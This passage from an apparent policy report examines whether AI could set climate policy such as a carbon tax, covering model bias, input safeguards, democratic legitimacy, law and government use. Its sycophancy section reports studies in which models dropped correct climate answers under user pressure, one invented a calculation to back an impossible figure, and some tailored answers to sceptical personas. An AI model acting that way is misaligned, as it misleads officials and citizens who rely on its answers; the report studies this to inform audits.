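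Some evidence supports a milder version of it. Lechtenbörger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tenzin Tamang and Ruilin Zheng, which found that language models systematically overestimate climate damage compared with the IPCC's projections. If models repeated the scientific consensus, they would match the IPCC. One possible reason they don't is that they are trained on far more journalism than science, and the worst projections get the most coverage.

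In 2024, Potsdam researchers published an estimate of a 19% income loss from climate change. Newspapers around the world reported the figure, but its retraction in December 2025 received less attention. A model that weighted claims by how often they appeared would keep using the 19% figure long after the retraction.

Lechtenbörger and colleagues also tested the models for bias on policy. They gave each model 16 settings from En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator, and asked it to create a climate policy by choosing a value for each, without saying what the policy should achieve. Most of the choices would have reduced emissions compared with current policy, with exceptions on bioenergy, nuclear power and population growth. This is weak evidence of bias, because someone who asks for a climate policy normally wants one that limits climate change. A better test would be to ask for an energy policy,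 or to give the model a budget that also had to cover hospitals.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that weighting evidence by its quality is not bias. Two research teams that reach the same result with different instruments provide more evidence than a thousand blog posts that repeat one claim, because repetition adds no evidence. A model that gave sceptics and the IPCC equal space would misinform a minister about the state of the research, just as a doctor would misinform a patient by giving equal time to a treatment that had failed every trial.

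This reply is right about conclusions backed by overwhelming evidence, such as the human cause of the warming. But it depends on the model weighing the quality of evidence, which training on text does not guarantee. A ministry could test this by showing a model a well-reviewed critique of a popular result, such as the one that exposed problems in the data from Uzbekistan, and then a poor critique of the same result. A model that weighs quality should revise its answer after the first and keep it after the second. A model that repeats the consensus would ignore both critiques, and one that tends to agree with its user would accept both.

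### When the user disagrees

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London presented the largest of these tests of climate answers, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at COP31 in November 2026. Global Issues carries the UN's news report on it as *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers examined up to 33 leading models. TechCentral.ie reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that they used nine sets of climate and environmental questions, two of them written for the study.

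The best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and a few came to endorse the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changes in answers came at the first sign of disagreement, before the researchers had offered any reason.

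*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with them. Starting from about 90%, they would still have been right 55% to 59% of the time, so they did not reverse eight answers in ten. Losing more than a third of their correct answers when users object would make them poor advisers, but they did not agree with everything users said.

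Lechtenbörger and colleagues found smaller effects with gentler pressure. They challenged each model once, whereas the UNESCO study did so repeatedly, which probably explains part of the difference. When the simulated user said only "I don't think that is true", the models gave in 8.3% of the time. This rose to 22.8% when the user claimed to have read a figure double the correct one. A plausible wrong number seems to be more persuasive than a plain denial. In one exchange, Llama 4 Scout correctly said that the oceans absorbed about 93% of the planet's extra heat. The user replied that the answer was 180%, which is impossible, and the model invented a calculation to support it.

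An official can get a different account of climate science without disputing any of it, because some chatbots adjust their answers to the user. At the COP30 summit in 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested three chatbots with two short descriptions of the person asking. One person trusted scientists and had supported the Covid-19 lockdowns, while the other disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and preferred online influencers. Neither description mentioned the climate. According to Global Witness's *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), Meta AI gave both much the same information. ChatGPT suggested some climate sceptics to the second person, with warnings about their reliability. Grok told that person that the climate crisis was uncertain and recommended "climate truth-tellers" whom fact-checkers list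 as sources of misinformation.

This test was small, with seven questions for each person, and campaigners chose the questions. In the benchmark, by contrast, Grok 4 was among the models least likely to accept a user's wrong number, so a ministry that tested only numerical facts would have rated Grok as one of the safest choices. A chatbot may refuse to change a figure for carbon dioxide and still adjust the tone of its advice to suit the listener. The two tests may also have used different versions of Grok.

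Setting a carbon tax depends less on textbook facts than on judgements about evidence and policy, and the models in the UNESCO study did worse on those judgements. Even the strongest got only 71% to 77% right when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. A program would need this skill to handle a dispute like the one over the Energy Department's review.

The policy questions were even harder. The researchers asked the models whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or exactly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a carbon tax alone would prevent 0.4°C of warming and a ban on coal power alone would prevent 0.3°C. Together they might prevent only 0.5°C, because the tax would have closed many of the coal plants anyway. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* describes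 656 questions, with the correct answers taken from En-ROADS. The models averaged 33.8%, while guessing among the three options would give 33.3%.

En-ROADS is itself only a model, so an answer that the test marks wrong might be right in the world, though answers at the level of chance don't look like a rival theory of how policies interact. A better objection is that nobody should ask a language model to do this from memory. With access to En-ROADS, it could run both policies and read off the result, much as a person would. Maria Perez-Ortiz, the study's senior author, who also worked on the multi-learner version of the AYS simulator, distinguishes asking AI "what we know about climate change" from asking it "what we should do about it".

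The language of the question also affects accuracy. The researchers tested five models in 13 languages and found an average accuracy of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. An official in Nairobi who asked in Swahili would get about one more wrong answer in every ten questions than a colleague who asked in English.

Translating everything into English might not solve the problem, however. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared three models on general questions in six languages. A model may agree with a user who is wrong because it lacks the right answer, or it may have the right answer and abandon it, which is true sycophancy. English usually produced the most accurate answers. Yet on one set of questions, the Qwen model's rate of true sycophancy was 64% in English and only 10% in Japanese. For that model,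 switching to English would improve the first answer but make the model much more likely to abandon it when a user disagrees.

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found that language affected how often every model tested agreed or disagreed with users. Newer models' protections against sycophancy appeared to work better in English and other widely used languages, the opposite of Qwen's pattern. A government would have to test its own model in its own language, since results for another model could mislead it.

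A language model's tendency to please its user becomes a risk when the model passes values from the research to an optimizer. If an official asks the model for a value of climate sensitivity, objects to 3°C and receives 2.5°C, the optimizer will calculate a tax from 2.5°C with no record that the first answer was different. A plain optimizer doesn't have this problem, because it neither converses with users nor tends to please them.

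### Ways to protect the inputs

The simplest remedy is to publish every source and figure the program uses. Publication allowed outsiders to find the false collapse in Uzbekistan's economy, and Dessler, Kopp and their colleagues to check the Energy Department's review claim by claim. It works only if the sources are real and someone has time to check them. Language models sometimes invent references, so an official would need to check that each one exists and supports the figure. Publication also doesn't prevent a bad choice of sources. The Energy Department, for example, published its review with references and invited comments.

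A government could also fix the dataset between reviews, so that neither a developer's update nor an official's objection could change it. The program would use a climate sensitivity of 3°C, for example, until a set date. This would deal with most of the sycophancy problem, because the optimizer would take the figure from a locked file rather than from a conversation. But it would also preserve mistakes, so a dataset fixed for five years in January 2025 could have kept the estimate of a 19% income loss until 2030. An emergency procedure for correcting errors would solve that, but governments and companies would immediately focus their pressure on it.

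Independent audits suit language models better, because no file lists the scientific assumptions behind their answers. An auditor could ask the same question in several languages, vary the description of the user and dispute correct answers, as the researchers did. Each audit covers only the version tested. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a personality update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had become too agreeable. If a ministry had audited the model before the update, its audit would not have covered the updated version. A contract could forbid the supplier to change the model between audits.

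Passing the test may not be enough either. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how models respond to users who doubt climate science. The models did not give fringe claims the same weight as established findings. They responded in three distinct ways, depending on whether and how clearly each model registered the user's scepticism internally. Behavioural tests could not distinguish these responses. A model that never detected the scepticism could appear as firm as one that detected it and kept to the evidence, but it might give way if a user expressed the same doubts more plainly. Auditors would therefore need access to the model's internals, which a company may refuse.

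Someone also has to decide which answers the auditor counts as correct. This is fairly easy for the physics of carbon dioxide but harder for damage estimates. An auditor who marked 6% as correct would fail a model that produced 17%, although researchers still disagree over the two figures. On questions like this, an audit can check whether a model's output describes the disagreement, and does so in the same way for everyone.

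The COP31 guidance, called the Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity, asks AI companies to assess their own systems. The UN, UNESCO and Brazil lead the initiative behind it. According to allAfrica's *New Initiative Targets AI and Reliable Climate Change Information*, the guidance also asks companies to publish what they find and disclose their use of energy, water and land. It asks governments to include reliable information in their AI strategies and climate plans. Germany has committed more than $2.2 million to the wider initiative for research and public campaigns.

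A ministry could compare published assessments before buying a model. But the companies would be assessing themselves, and the guidance is voluntary. It mainly covers what the public learns from chatbots, so it leaves open who should choose the figures for a program that sets policy. Under it, governments should also protect the integrity of climate information, but a government may be the one changing that information.

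A more specific safeguard would require officials, before changing any input, to publish the tax under the old and new figures, the evidence for the change and the name of whoever approved it. An official who replaced a sensitivity of 3°C with 2°C would have to announce that the tax was falling from $60 to $27. Members of parliament might still allow the change, but they could no longer treat it as a technical correction.

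## Would a machine's decision be legitimate?

If a program raised a country's carbon tax from $60 to $72 a tonne and published every figure it had used, drivers could see why they were paying more, but they could still ask what gave a program the right to charge them. A decision is legitimate when the people who must obey it have good reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen something else. Social scientists also call a decision legitimate when people do accept it, which a survey can measure. People sometimes accept unfair decisions and reject fair ones, so a decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

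Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy if citizens had a say in it, throughput legitimacy if the procedure was fair and open, and output legitimacy if the result is good.

### The three kinds applied to a carbon tax

Suppose parliament passes a law in 2027 that lets a program set the tax every January, and in 2035 the program sets it at $72. Elected members voted for that law, much as they might vote to let a central bank set interest rates. This gives the tax some input legitimacy as long as a later parliament can repeal the law by an ordinary vote. Someone who turned 18 in 2034 had no say in 2027 but can support a party that promises to switch the program off. Making the law harder to repeal would reassure investors but take away some of that voter's say.

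A program could do well on throughput legitimacy because it can apply one published formula to everybody, whereas party leaders may settle a budget overnight behind closed doors. But if the program is a neural network, publishing it doesn't explain why the tax is $72 rather than $65. People affected by its decisions also wouldn't get a hearing unless the law required one. A haulier who thinks the data on lorries are out of date can complain to a minister, who has some reason to listen before the next election.

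The program's strongest claim is to output legitimacy, because it might cut emissions at a lower cost than politicians would. But a low-income driver and a resident of a sinking island may disagree about whether $72 was a good result, and both would wait decades for most of the benefit.

### Sætra's magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra tests the idea of rule by machine against five objections. Sætra starts from three premises: that politics should first identify a society's basic moral values, and policies should be judged by them; that governments should adopt the policies that best serve those values; and that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in some areas, including complex economic questions. Together, these premises imply that AI should have the power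 to make policy in those areas.

He assumes the third premise for the sake of argument and says readers can treat the paper as "null and void" if that premise never comes true. He calls the defence shallow partly because it leaves out bias, privacy and personal freedom.

To set aside technical doubts, he imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it clearly outperforms human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. The five objections are reasons a society might refuse to use it.

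One objection to letting a machine decide is that taking part in politics may be good for people in itself. Aristotle thought that humans fulfil their nature by governing themselves together. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens are politically active now. This reply works for a carbon tax, which hardly any citizen has helped to set. It works less well for choosing the sites of wind turbines or sea walls, where residents attend hearings and go to court.

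A related objection is that people won't regard a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. Sætra answers that they would still take part, by debating the society's values and direction. That debate might even be easier to join than today's politics, because it would leave out the technical detail, which would be equally closed to everyone. He also cites Thomas Hobbes, who held that a government earns its authority by keeping people safe. His example of participation in design is WeBuildAI, where people helped shape the algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient and people thought it fairer.

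This reply depends on separating values from technical detail, which is hard to do in climate policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that parliament tells a program to reach net zero emissions at the lowest cost while protecting poor households. One series of carbon prices costs the country $100 billion, of which poor households pay $30 billion. Another costs $110 billion, but poor households pay only $15 billion. The program should choose the second series if each dollar a poor household pays counts as two, but the first if it counts as one and a half. People could debate fairness and agree almost completely without settling which number to use.

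Sætra's reply would hold if Parliament voted on the number itself, but that would bring the technical detail back into politics. *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), the text of a conference talk, runs into the same difficulty. It borrows a principle from computer science that separates mechanism (how a system does something) from policy (what the system should do). On this view, AI may help to run the low-level mechanisms of government but has "no legitimate role" in policy. People would argue about whether the weight on a poor household's dollar is mechanism or policy.

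### Morality, secrecy and blame

Another objection is that computers lack morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's lives. Sætra answers that this would rule out self-driving cars, fraud detection and even the systems that help drivers brake. His examples show that the objection is too broad, but they don't show that AI should set a carbon tax, because nearly everyone agrees on what brakes are for and there is no such agreement about a carbon tax. Sætra also argues that a machine without morals can't be corrupted by power. That doesn't address the machine's makers, and Sætra himself warns that putting AI in power partly means putting the companies that build it in power, and that most of them want to maximize profit.

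The fourth objection is that people can't control what they can't understand. Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that people could judge the machine by its results. He cites the philosopher John Danaher's rejoinder that already having a problem is no excuse for accepting a worse version of it. Sætra answers that AI only has to improve on the present system.

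Judging a program by its results works well in chess, where a game ends within hours. In climate policy, it works better for some goals than others. If parliament asks for a 5% cut in emissions every year, anyone can check within a few years whether the program is meeting that target. But no one now alive will see the full result if the goal is the lowest combined cost of climate damage and emissions cuts over a century. The magical box had passed rigorous tests before anyone considered using it, whereas a real program that balances costs against damage could not have passed equivalent tests.

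The last objection is that ministers could not be held accountable for the machine as they are for their officials, because they would not control it. Sætra suggests making the machine's producers legally responsible, or creating a human council to supervise it. A council would add to the machine's legitimacy only if its members could recognize a bad decision, and he accepts that few people have the skill to do so. He treats educating the population as a precondition for the whole arrangement.

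He also requires that people keep democratic control of the basic goals and have a backup in case the system fails. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many programs trained on normal behaviour performed poorly. A carbon tax program trained on ordinary years could do the same if a war cut off gas supplies. He concludes that none of the five objections defeats AI technocracy if governments meet these conditions.

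His replies are most convincing when the task is narrow, parliament has set a numerical goal, and results arrive soon. A program that adjusts the carbon tax to meet yearly emissions limits comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, unlike one that decides how much warming is worth preventing.

According to the University of Oslo, Sætra argues that if human involvement in politics really matters to us, we may need "new, and stronger, defences" of it. He does not campaign for rule by machine. His co-author Coeckelbergh is firmer, and says in *AI development must be guided by global unity, ethics* (2024) that people must keep control of political and social decisions. He warns that relying only on technology to deal with climate change could take away human judgement.

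### Can a society settle its values first?

In Sætra's scheme, people agree on values and then leave the policies to the machine. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, give a reason to doubt that politics can settle values first and policies afterwards. They argue that people disagree about climate policy because their values and interests differ, so often no single policy is best. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who uses "agonism" to mean a struggle between opponents who accept each other's positions as legitimate. In their view, this struggle is part of what makes a choice democratic, and an algorithm that returns one optimal policy removes it.

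People who lose a vote know they were outnumbered and can try again, but labelling an answer "optimal" implies that anyone who disagrees is wrong. Conflict can also change what a society wants. An argument over a fuel tax might reveal that rural drivers have no buses and lead parliament to pay for some, although nobody had listed rural transport among the goals. A program with a fixed objective function would keep looking for the best tax rather than add rural transport to its goals.

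Machen and Pearce expect that if people can't express disagreement through politics, they will resist more strongly outside it. They cite the British students who protested in the streets in August 2020 against an algorithm that calculated their school grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. The government gave way. The protests are a good example of people rejecting a decision by formula, though many students were presumably angry about the grades as well as the method. But France's *gilets jaunes* protested just as fiercely against a fuel tax from an elected government.

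Some critics argue that AI could weaken democratic control of climate policy. It could narrow the options before the public debate begins, because it relies on machine-readable data. For example, a farming program that maximizes yields and carbon savings may push out traditional ways of managing land that protect wildlife but are hard to measure. Choosing how much weight to give each goal is also a political decision, yet the public rarely sees those weights.

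AI could also narrow the range of people who contribute. Machen and Pearce say they have seen this happen with integrated assessment models, which shifted influence from atmospheric physicists and field ecologists to modellers and statisticians. A chatbot that answers questions about IPCC reports lets more people look up the science, but it doesn't give them a part in the decision.

Finally, AI could divide responsibility among so many people, companies and programs that nobody clearly holds it. Machen and Pearce contrast this with emergency rule, where everyone knows which leader has the powers and the powers are supposed to end. AI can spread through everyday administration without a visible person in charge or an end date.

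Their remedy is limited use, under four principles:

- Developers should build AI for specific tasks, and governments should treat it as one source of knowledge among many.
- Its findings should go into strong debates among experts and the public, and AI ethics should make room for legitimate disagreement alongside fairness, transparency and accountability.
- Experts and the public should also have more say inside the systems, so that they can challenge the values built into them.
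- Governments should value knowledge that is hard to put into numbers.

These principles suit a program that advises and leave little room for one that sets the tax alone. But they also don't provide a way to end the debate when the government needs a rate in January. Democracies usually end it with a vote, and the outvoted minority still has to pay the tax.

In *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut*, the political theorist Nardine Alnemr reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. The paper builds on the philosopher Cristina Lafont's criticism of political "shortcuts" that skip the slow work of convincing fellow citizens. Alnemr argues that letting algorithms govern is another such shortcut, and that it leaves people with less voice and fewer chances to take part in civic life. A supporter of strong climate policy might accept that loss to avoid decades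 of delay. People who argue for authoritarian power in an emergency make the same trade, and both would have to prove that the shortcut brings the results they want.

### Experts already do some of this

Much of what Machen and Pearce fear from AI has already happened without it. They say themselves that integrated assessment models help shape decisions about which places to protect from climate change and which to abandon. American voters did not choose the discount rate used to calculate the official social cost of carbon. If this kind of expert influence is acceptable in a democracy, using AI for the same work needs no special justification.

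Software can also widen the options. The JUSTICE researchers gave readers 22 climate policies to compare, whereas an established model had produced a single policy. A parliament that saw all 22 would have more options to debate. Machen and Pearce's warning therefore applies more to how people use a program than to AI itself.

This is a strong reply in defense of AI that advises, but it doesn't justify full delegation. An expert who narrows the options still has to take the result to a minister, who can ask why and say no, and full delegation removes that step.

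Human approval can also become a formality even though the law still requires it. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* describes a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to maximize employment. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations but questioned fewer than 1% of them. The recommendations may have been very good, or the clerks may have been short of time. Either way, a minister who approved 99 out of 100 proposed carbon taxes would add little to their legitimacy unless there was evidence that the minister had examined them.

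### What people accept in experiments

In the summer of 2022, Lünich and colleagues tested whether citizens would accept such decisions, in an experiment with 1,205 Germans on choosing sites for wind turbines. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Each participant read one of four short texts. In two of them, an AI system proposed the sites, using technical data and information on local people and their acceptance of turbines, while in the other two a citizens' council proposed them. The regional authority made the final decision in every version.

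Participants then rated, on five-point scales, whether people like them could influence the decision (input) and whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput). They also rated whether the decision would achieve its goals and whether they agreed with it (two measures of output).

Two of the three researchers had already tested full automation in April 2019, when they asked 572 members of a German online panel about three ways of deciding how to divide the EU budget: politicians decided alone, politicians chose among an AI system's proposals, or the system decided alone. The table shows how much higher people rated the purely human decision in both experiments. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant by the usual standard.

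| What people rated | Wind sites: human over AI-supported | EU budget: human over AI-supported | EU budget: human over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say (input) | 0.23* | 0.26* | 0.49* |
| Process (throughput) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.35* |
| Reaching the goals (output) | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22* |
| Agreement with the decision (output) | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.35* |

In the wind experiment, the AI-supported decision scored slightly lower on input (a standardised effect of 0.12). The researchers detected no difference on the other measures. The sample was large enough that a gap of much more than 0.1 points on process or goals is unlikely, so this is better evidence of similarity than most null results.

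The gap in input legitimacy may not be due to AI. The human version included a citizens' council, which few German planning decisions do, so it gave people more of a say than they usually get. Lünich and colleagues think the gap might shrink if AI were compared with ordinary administration.

These results are weak evidence about a machine that sets a carbon tax without approval, because people made the final decision in every version. The EU budget experiment is closer to that case. People rated the AI system lower on every measure when it decided alone, even though they had read that it would use all the available data to produce optimal results. The difference in agreement disappeared when politicians made the final decision. Human approval seems to matter a good deal to people, which makes the case of the Polish clerks more troubling.

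Half of the texts in the wind experiment also presented energy supply as a matter of national security and quoted the economy minister, Robert Habeck, describing energy as a weapon. If a sense of threat made people keener to hand decisions to machines, the AI-supported version should have gained from this, but it did not. The comparison was fairly weak, though, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already put energy security in the news, and people who read the other texts also thought that security played a moderate part. The result does not support the idea that a climate emergency would make delegation more acceptable, but it doesn't rule the idea out.

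People's attitudes to wind power predicted their ratings much better than who had proposed the sites. The standardised association with agreement was 0.63 for attitudes and 0.02 for the type of decision. People who liked turbines also rated the process as fairer. The link with attitudes is a correlation, but it suggests that many opponents of a carbon tax would call it illegitimate whether a parliament or a program had set it.

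Results from general surveys are less consistent. Lünich and colleagues cite a 2023 German survey in which about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. In 2019, a survey for the Center for the Governance of Change, at IE University in Spain, found that 25% of Europeans would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. Two years later, the centre asked about giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm, and 51% of the Europeans it surveyed were in favour. This is a different proposal, and the answers may also reflect what people think of politicians. Both experiments and all three surveys are at least three years old, and some predate ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since.

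### Using AI to help citizens decide

AI could also be used to give citizens a larger say. In *Artificial Intelligence, Climate Change and Innovative Democratic Governance*, the policy researcher Florian Cortez (2023) describes a dilemma in which consulting the public makes climate policy more legitimate but slower. He argues that digital tools could make it easier for many people to discuss and shape a policy, and that their support might then allow faster change. He points to Taiwan, which has tried platforms designed to encourage conversation between people with opposing views. He also cites a study of many countries from 1990 to 2020 that linked civil society participation to lower emissions in democracies, but only in the long run.

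Discussion can help with a problem that no optimizer can solve. Suppose a country has three equal groups of voters and three possible carbon taxes.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $30 | $60 | $90 |
| Moderate | $60 | $90 | $30 |
| All or nothing | $90 | $30 | $60 |

Two groups out of three prefer $30 to $60, two prefer $60 to $90, and two prefer $90 to $30. Each amount loses to another by majority vote, so a program told to follow the majority would have no winner to choose. If discussion persuades one of the two groups that prefer $30 to $60 to switch, $60 beats both alternatives. Cortez reports early evidence that discussion can align preferences in this way, from deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue. Other researchers dispute that evidence.

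The best-known test of AI as a mediator is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

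More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The lead is modest, but a program can mediate thousands of groups at once, and trained mediators are scarce.

The machine doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believed that a carbon tax had no effect on emissions, it could help them agree on a statement saying so. Seeking agreement also favors vague statements. "Everyone should pay a fair share" might please drivers, islanders and cement companies, but a finance ministry couldn't use it to work out what to charge. Mouffe's followers would object to the search for common ground itself, since it can hide a conflict that people need to have. A mediator could meet part of that objection by also reporting where the group still disagrees.

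Cortez warns that online participation would give less of a say to people without good internet access. A fuel tax, for example, falls heavily on people in remote areas, who may also have the worst connections. Cortez also warns that well-funded interests could run campaigns to manipulate the discussion, and that moving politics online could make it more polarized.

Such tools leave the decision with people, so they avoid the main objection to delegation, but they can still limit people to a narrow set of options. Machen and Pearce credit Britain's climate assemblies with showing what public participation can achieve, but they warn that such exercises lose legitimacy when experts offer too few choices. For example, an assembly that may choose only between a tax of $60 and one of $80 cannot recommend a railway instead.

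## Who would answer for the decision, and could it be reversed?

A finance minister who sets a bad carbon tax can lose office, and a court can cancel the tax if the minister broke the law in setting it. An AI system holds no office, so if it sets the tax, some person or institution has to answer for the decision. The law also limits how much of the decision a legislature may hand over.

### What American law allows

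The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Congress can let an agency work out the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied this test leniently and have accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest".

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that a program should pass this test easily, because it can't optimize anything until someone gives it an objective function, and a formula is far more precise than "the public interest". Their argument holds if Congress writes the formula. But if Congress asks only for "the best carbon tax" and a contractor chooses the discount rate, the contractor has made the policy, even though the formula is still precise.

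American courts are stricter when Congress gives power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lehr expect courts to be less strict about algorithms, because an algorithm has no interests of its own and officials can reject its results or switch it off. They see an algorithm as a kind of measuring instrument, like the thermometer officials use when deciding how cold to store fish. They also cite a case in which a court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rely on a private company's measurements of radio audiences, because the FCC still decided which stations could combine.

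The thermometer comparison suits a program that estimates emissions better than one that sets a carbon tax. Good thermometers should agree when they measure the same temperature, but the taxes set by two sound optimizers can differ threefold because their designers chose different discount rates.

A later Supreme Court decision helps their case. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for services such as rural phone lines. Each quarter, a private non-profit company estimates how much money the scheme will need, and the resulting charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. This resembles a carbon tax that rises automatically unless officials object. The Court accepted the arrangement because Congress had given enough guidance and the FCC kept the final say.

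Other rulings make it harder for an agency to adopt such a program on its own initiative. Coglianese and Lehr expected judges to defer to an agency that read an ambiguous statute as permitting one, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. In a 2022 case about power plant emissions, the Court ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, which would surely include a national carbon tax.

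An agency must also give reasons for a rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency can't connect its choice to the facts. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency could meet this duty by disclosing the objective function, the method of optimizing it and the input variables, since judges rarely second-guess complex technical models. But they acknowledge that the case for a new rule rests on the effects it will cause, and machine learning predicts outcomes but can't by itself show what causes them. They suggest putting the learning program inside a simulated economy, much as climate researchers have done, but warn that regulators may not understand a complicated system well enough to simulate it.

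If the tax changes every January and each change is a new rule, each one needs public comment unless an exemption applies. A single rule could instead state that the algorithm will set the tax from now on, whatever figure it produces. Full delegation requires this second approach, but Coglianese and Lehr think it might not meet the duty to give reasons.

Coglianese's *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) suggests that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice does. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* adds that the errors and biases of human officials have sometimes led to tragedies. This is a fair warning against comparing a machine with a perfect official, but it supports automating a safety inspection, where everyone can agree on what an error is, more than it supports automating a choice between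 Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates.

### What European law covers

The EU treaties let legislators delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law to the European Commission. Parliament and the member states would have to make the important choices themselves, as they did when they set the thresholds of the market stability reserve.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. A program that disconnects part of a grid to prevent an accident could fall under those duties. Setting general policy is not on the list, so a program that chooses a carbon tax would not. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) overstates the Act by describing it as requiring a person to sign off every algorithm that influences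 public administration. EU data protection law restricts some decisions that machines make alone, but only those about individuals, so it wouldn't cover a tax rate that applies to everybody.

Even the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them from August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as energy supply and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, see a general softening of AI regulation in the EU, the United States and China since 2024.

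### How far governments have gone

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot that had helped people use a government website, as a minister responsible for public contracts. He promised tenders completely free of corruption. But DW reports that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and that the decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for the virtual minister.

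El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer. Rama said he was not delegating final decisions. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, he said that a human commission would still decide each tender using the information Diella provided, and that anyone could check the process by hand.

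A year after the appointment, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) quotes the head of the procurement agency as saying the project was still in development. The opposition had asked the Constitutional Court who answers for Diella's decisions. In a case about rigged tenders, prosecutors had charged the director of the agency that built Diella, though nothing suggested that anyone had used Diella to break the rules.

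In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement with Diella, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Under the new purchasing model, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*), both of which come before the decision.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that a new government office would use AI to help draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The Financial Times reported that officials expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%. The plan gave AI no power to enact laws.

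The US Department of Transportation described leaving the least work to people. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and wanted rules ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. In the presenter's demonstration, Gemini produced a document that appeared to lack the text of the regulation.

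Staff also recalled hearing that most of the text in the preambles of these documents is "word salad". The preamble is where an American agency explains why it chose a rule. If officials choose a carbon tax and then ask a language model to justify it, they can produce fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the choice.

None of these governments gave a machine the final decision on a policy. The systems that decide alone handle much narrower tasks. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of Los Angeles, where software sets the traffic lights and no official can explain why a particular light turned red when it did. Drivers put up with this because a badly timed light delays them by only a minute.

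### Why a signature may not be control

In all three countries, a person is supposed to approve what the system produces, but this adds little protection if that person would approve anything.

Wrong suggestions can badly mislead even experts. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

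Officials may trust machines no more than they trust people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. It found no evidence that participants followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because a scandal over childcare benefits had recently exposed the harm done by a discriminatory government algorithm.

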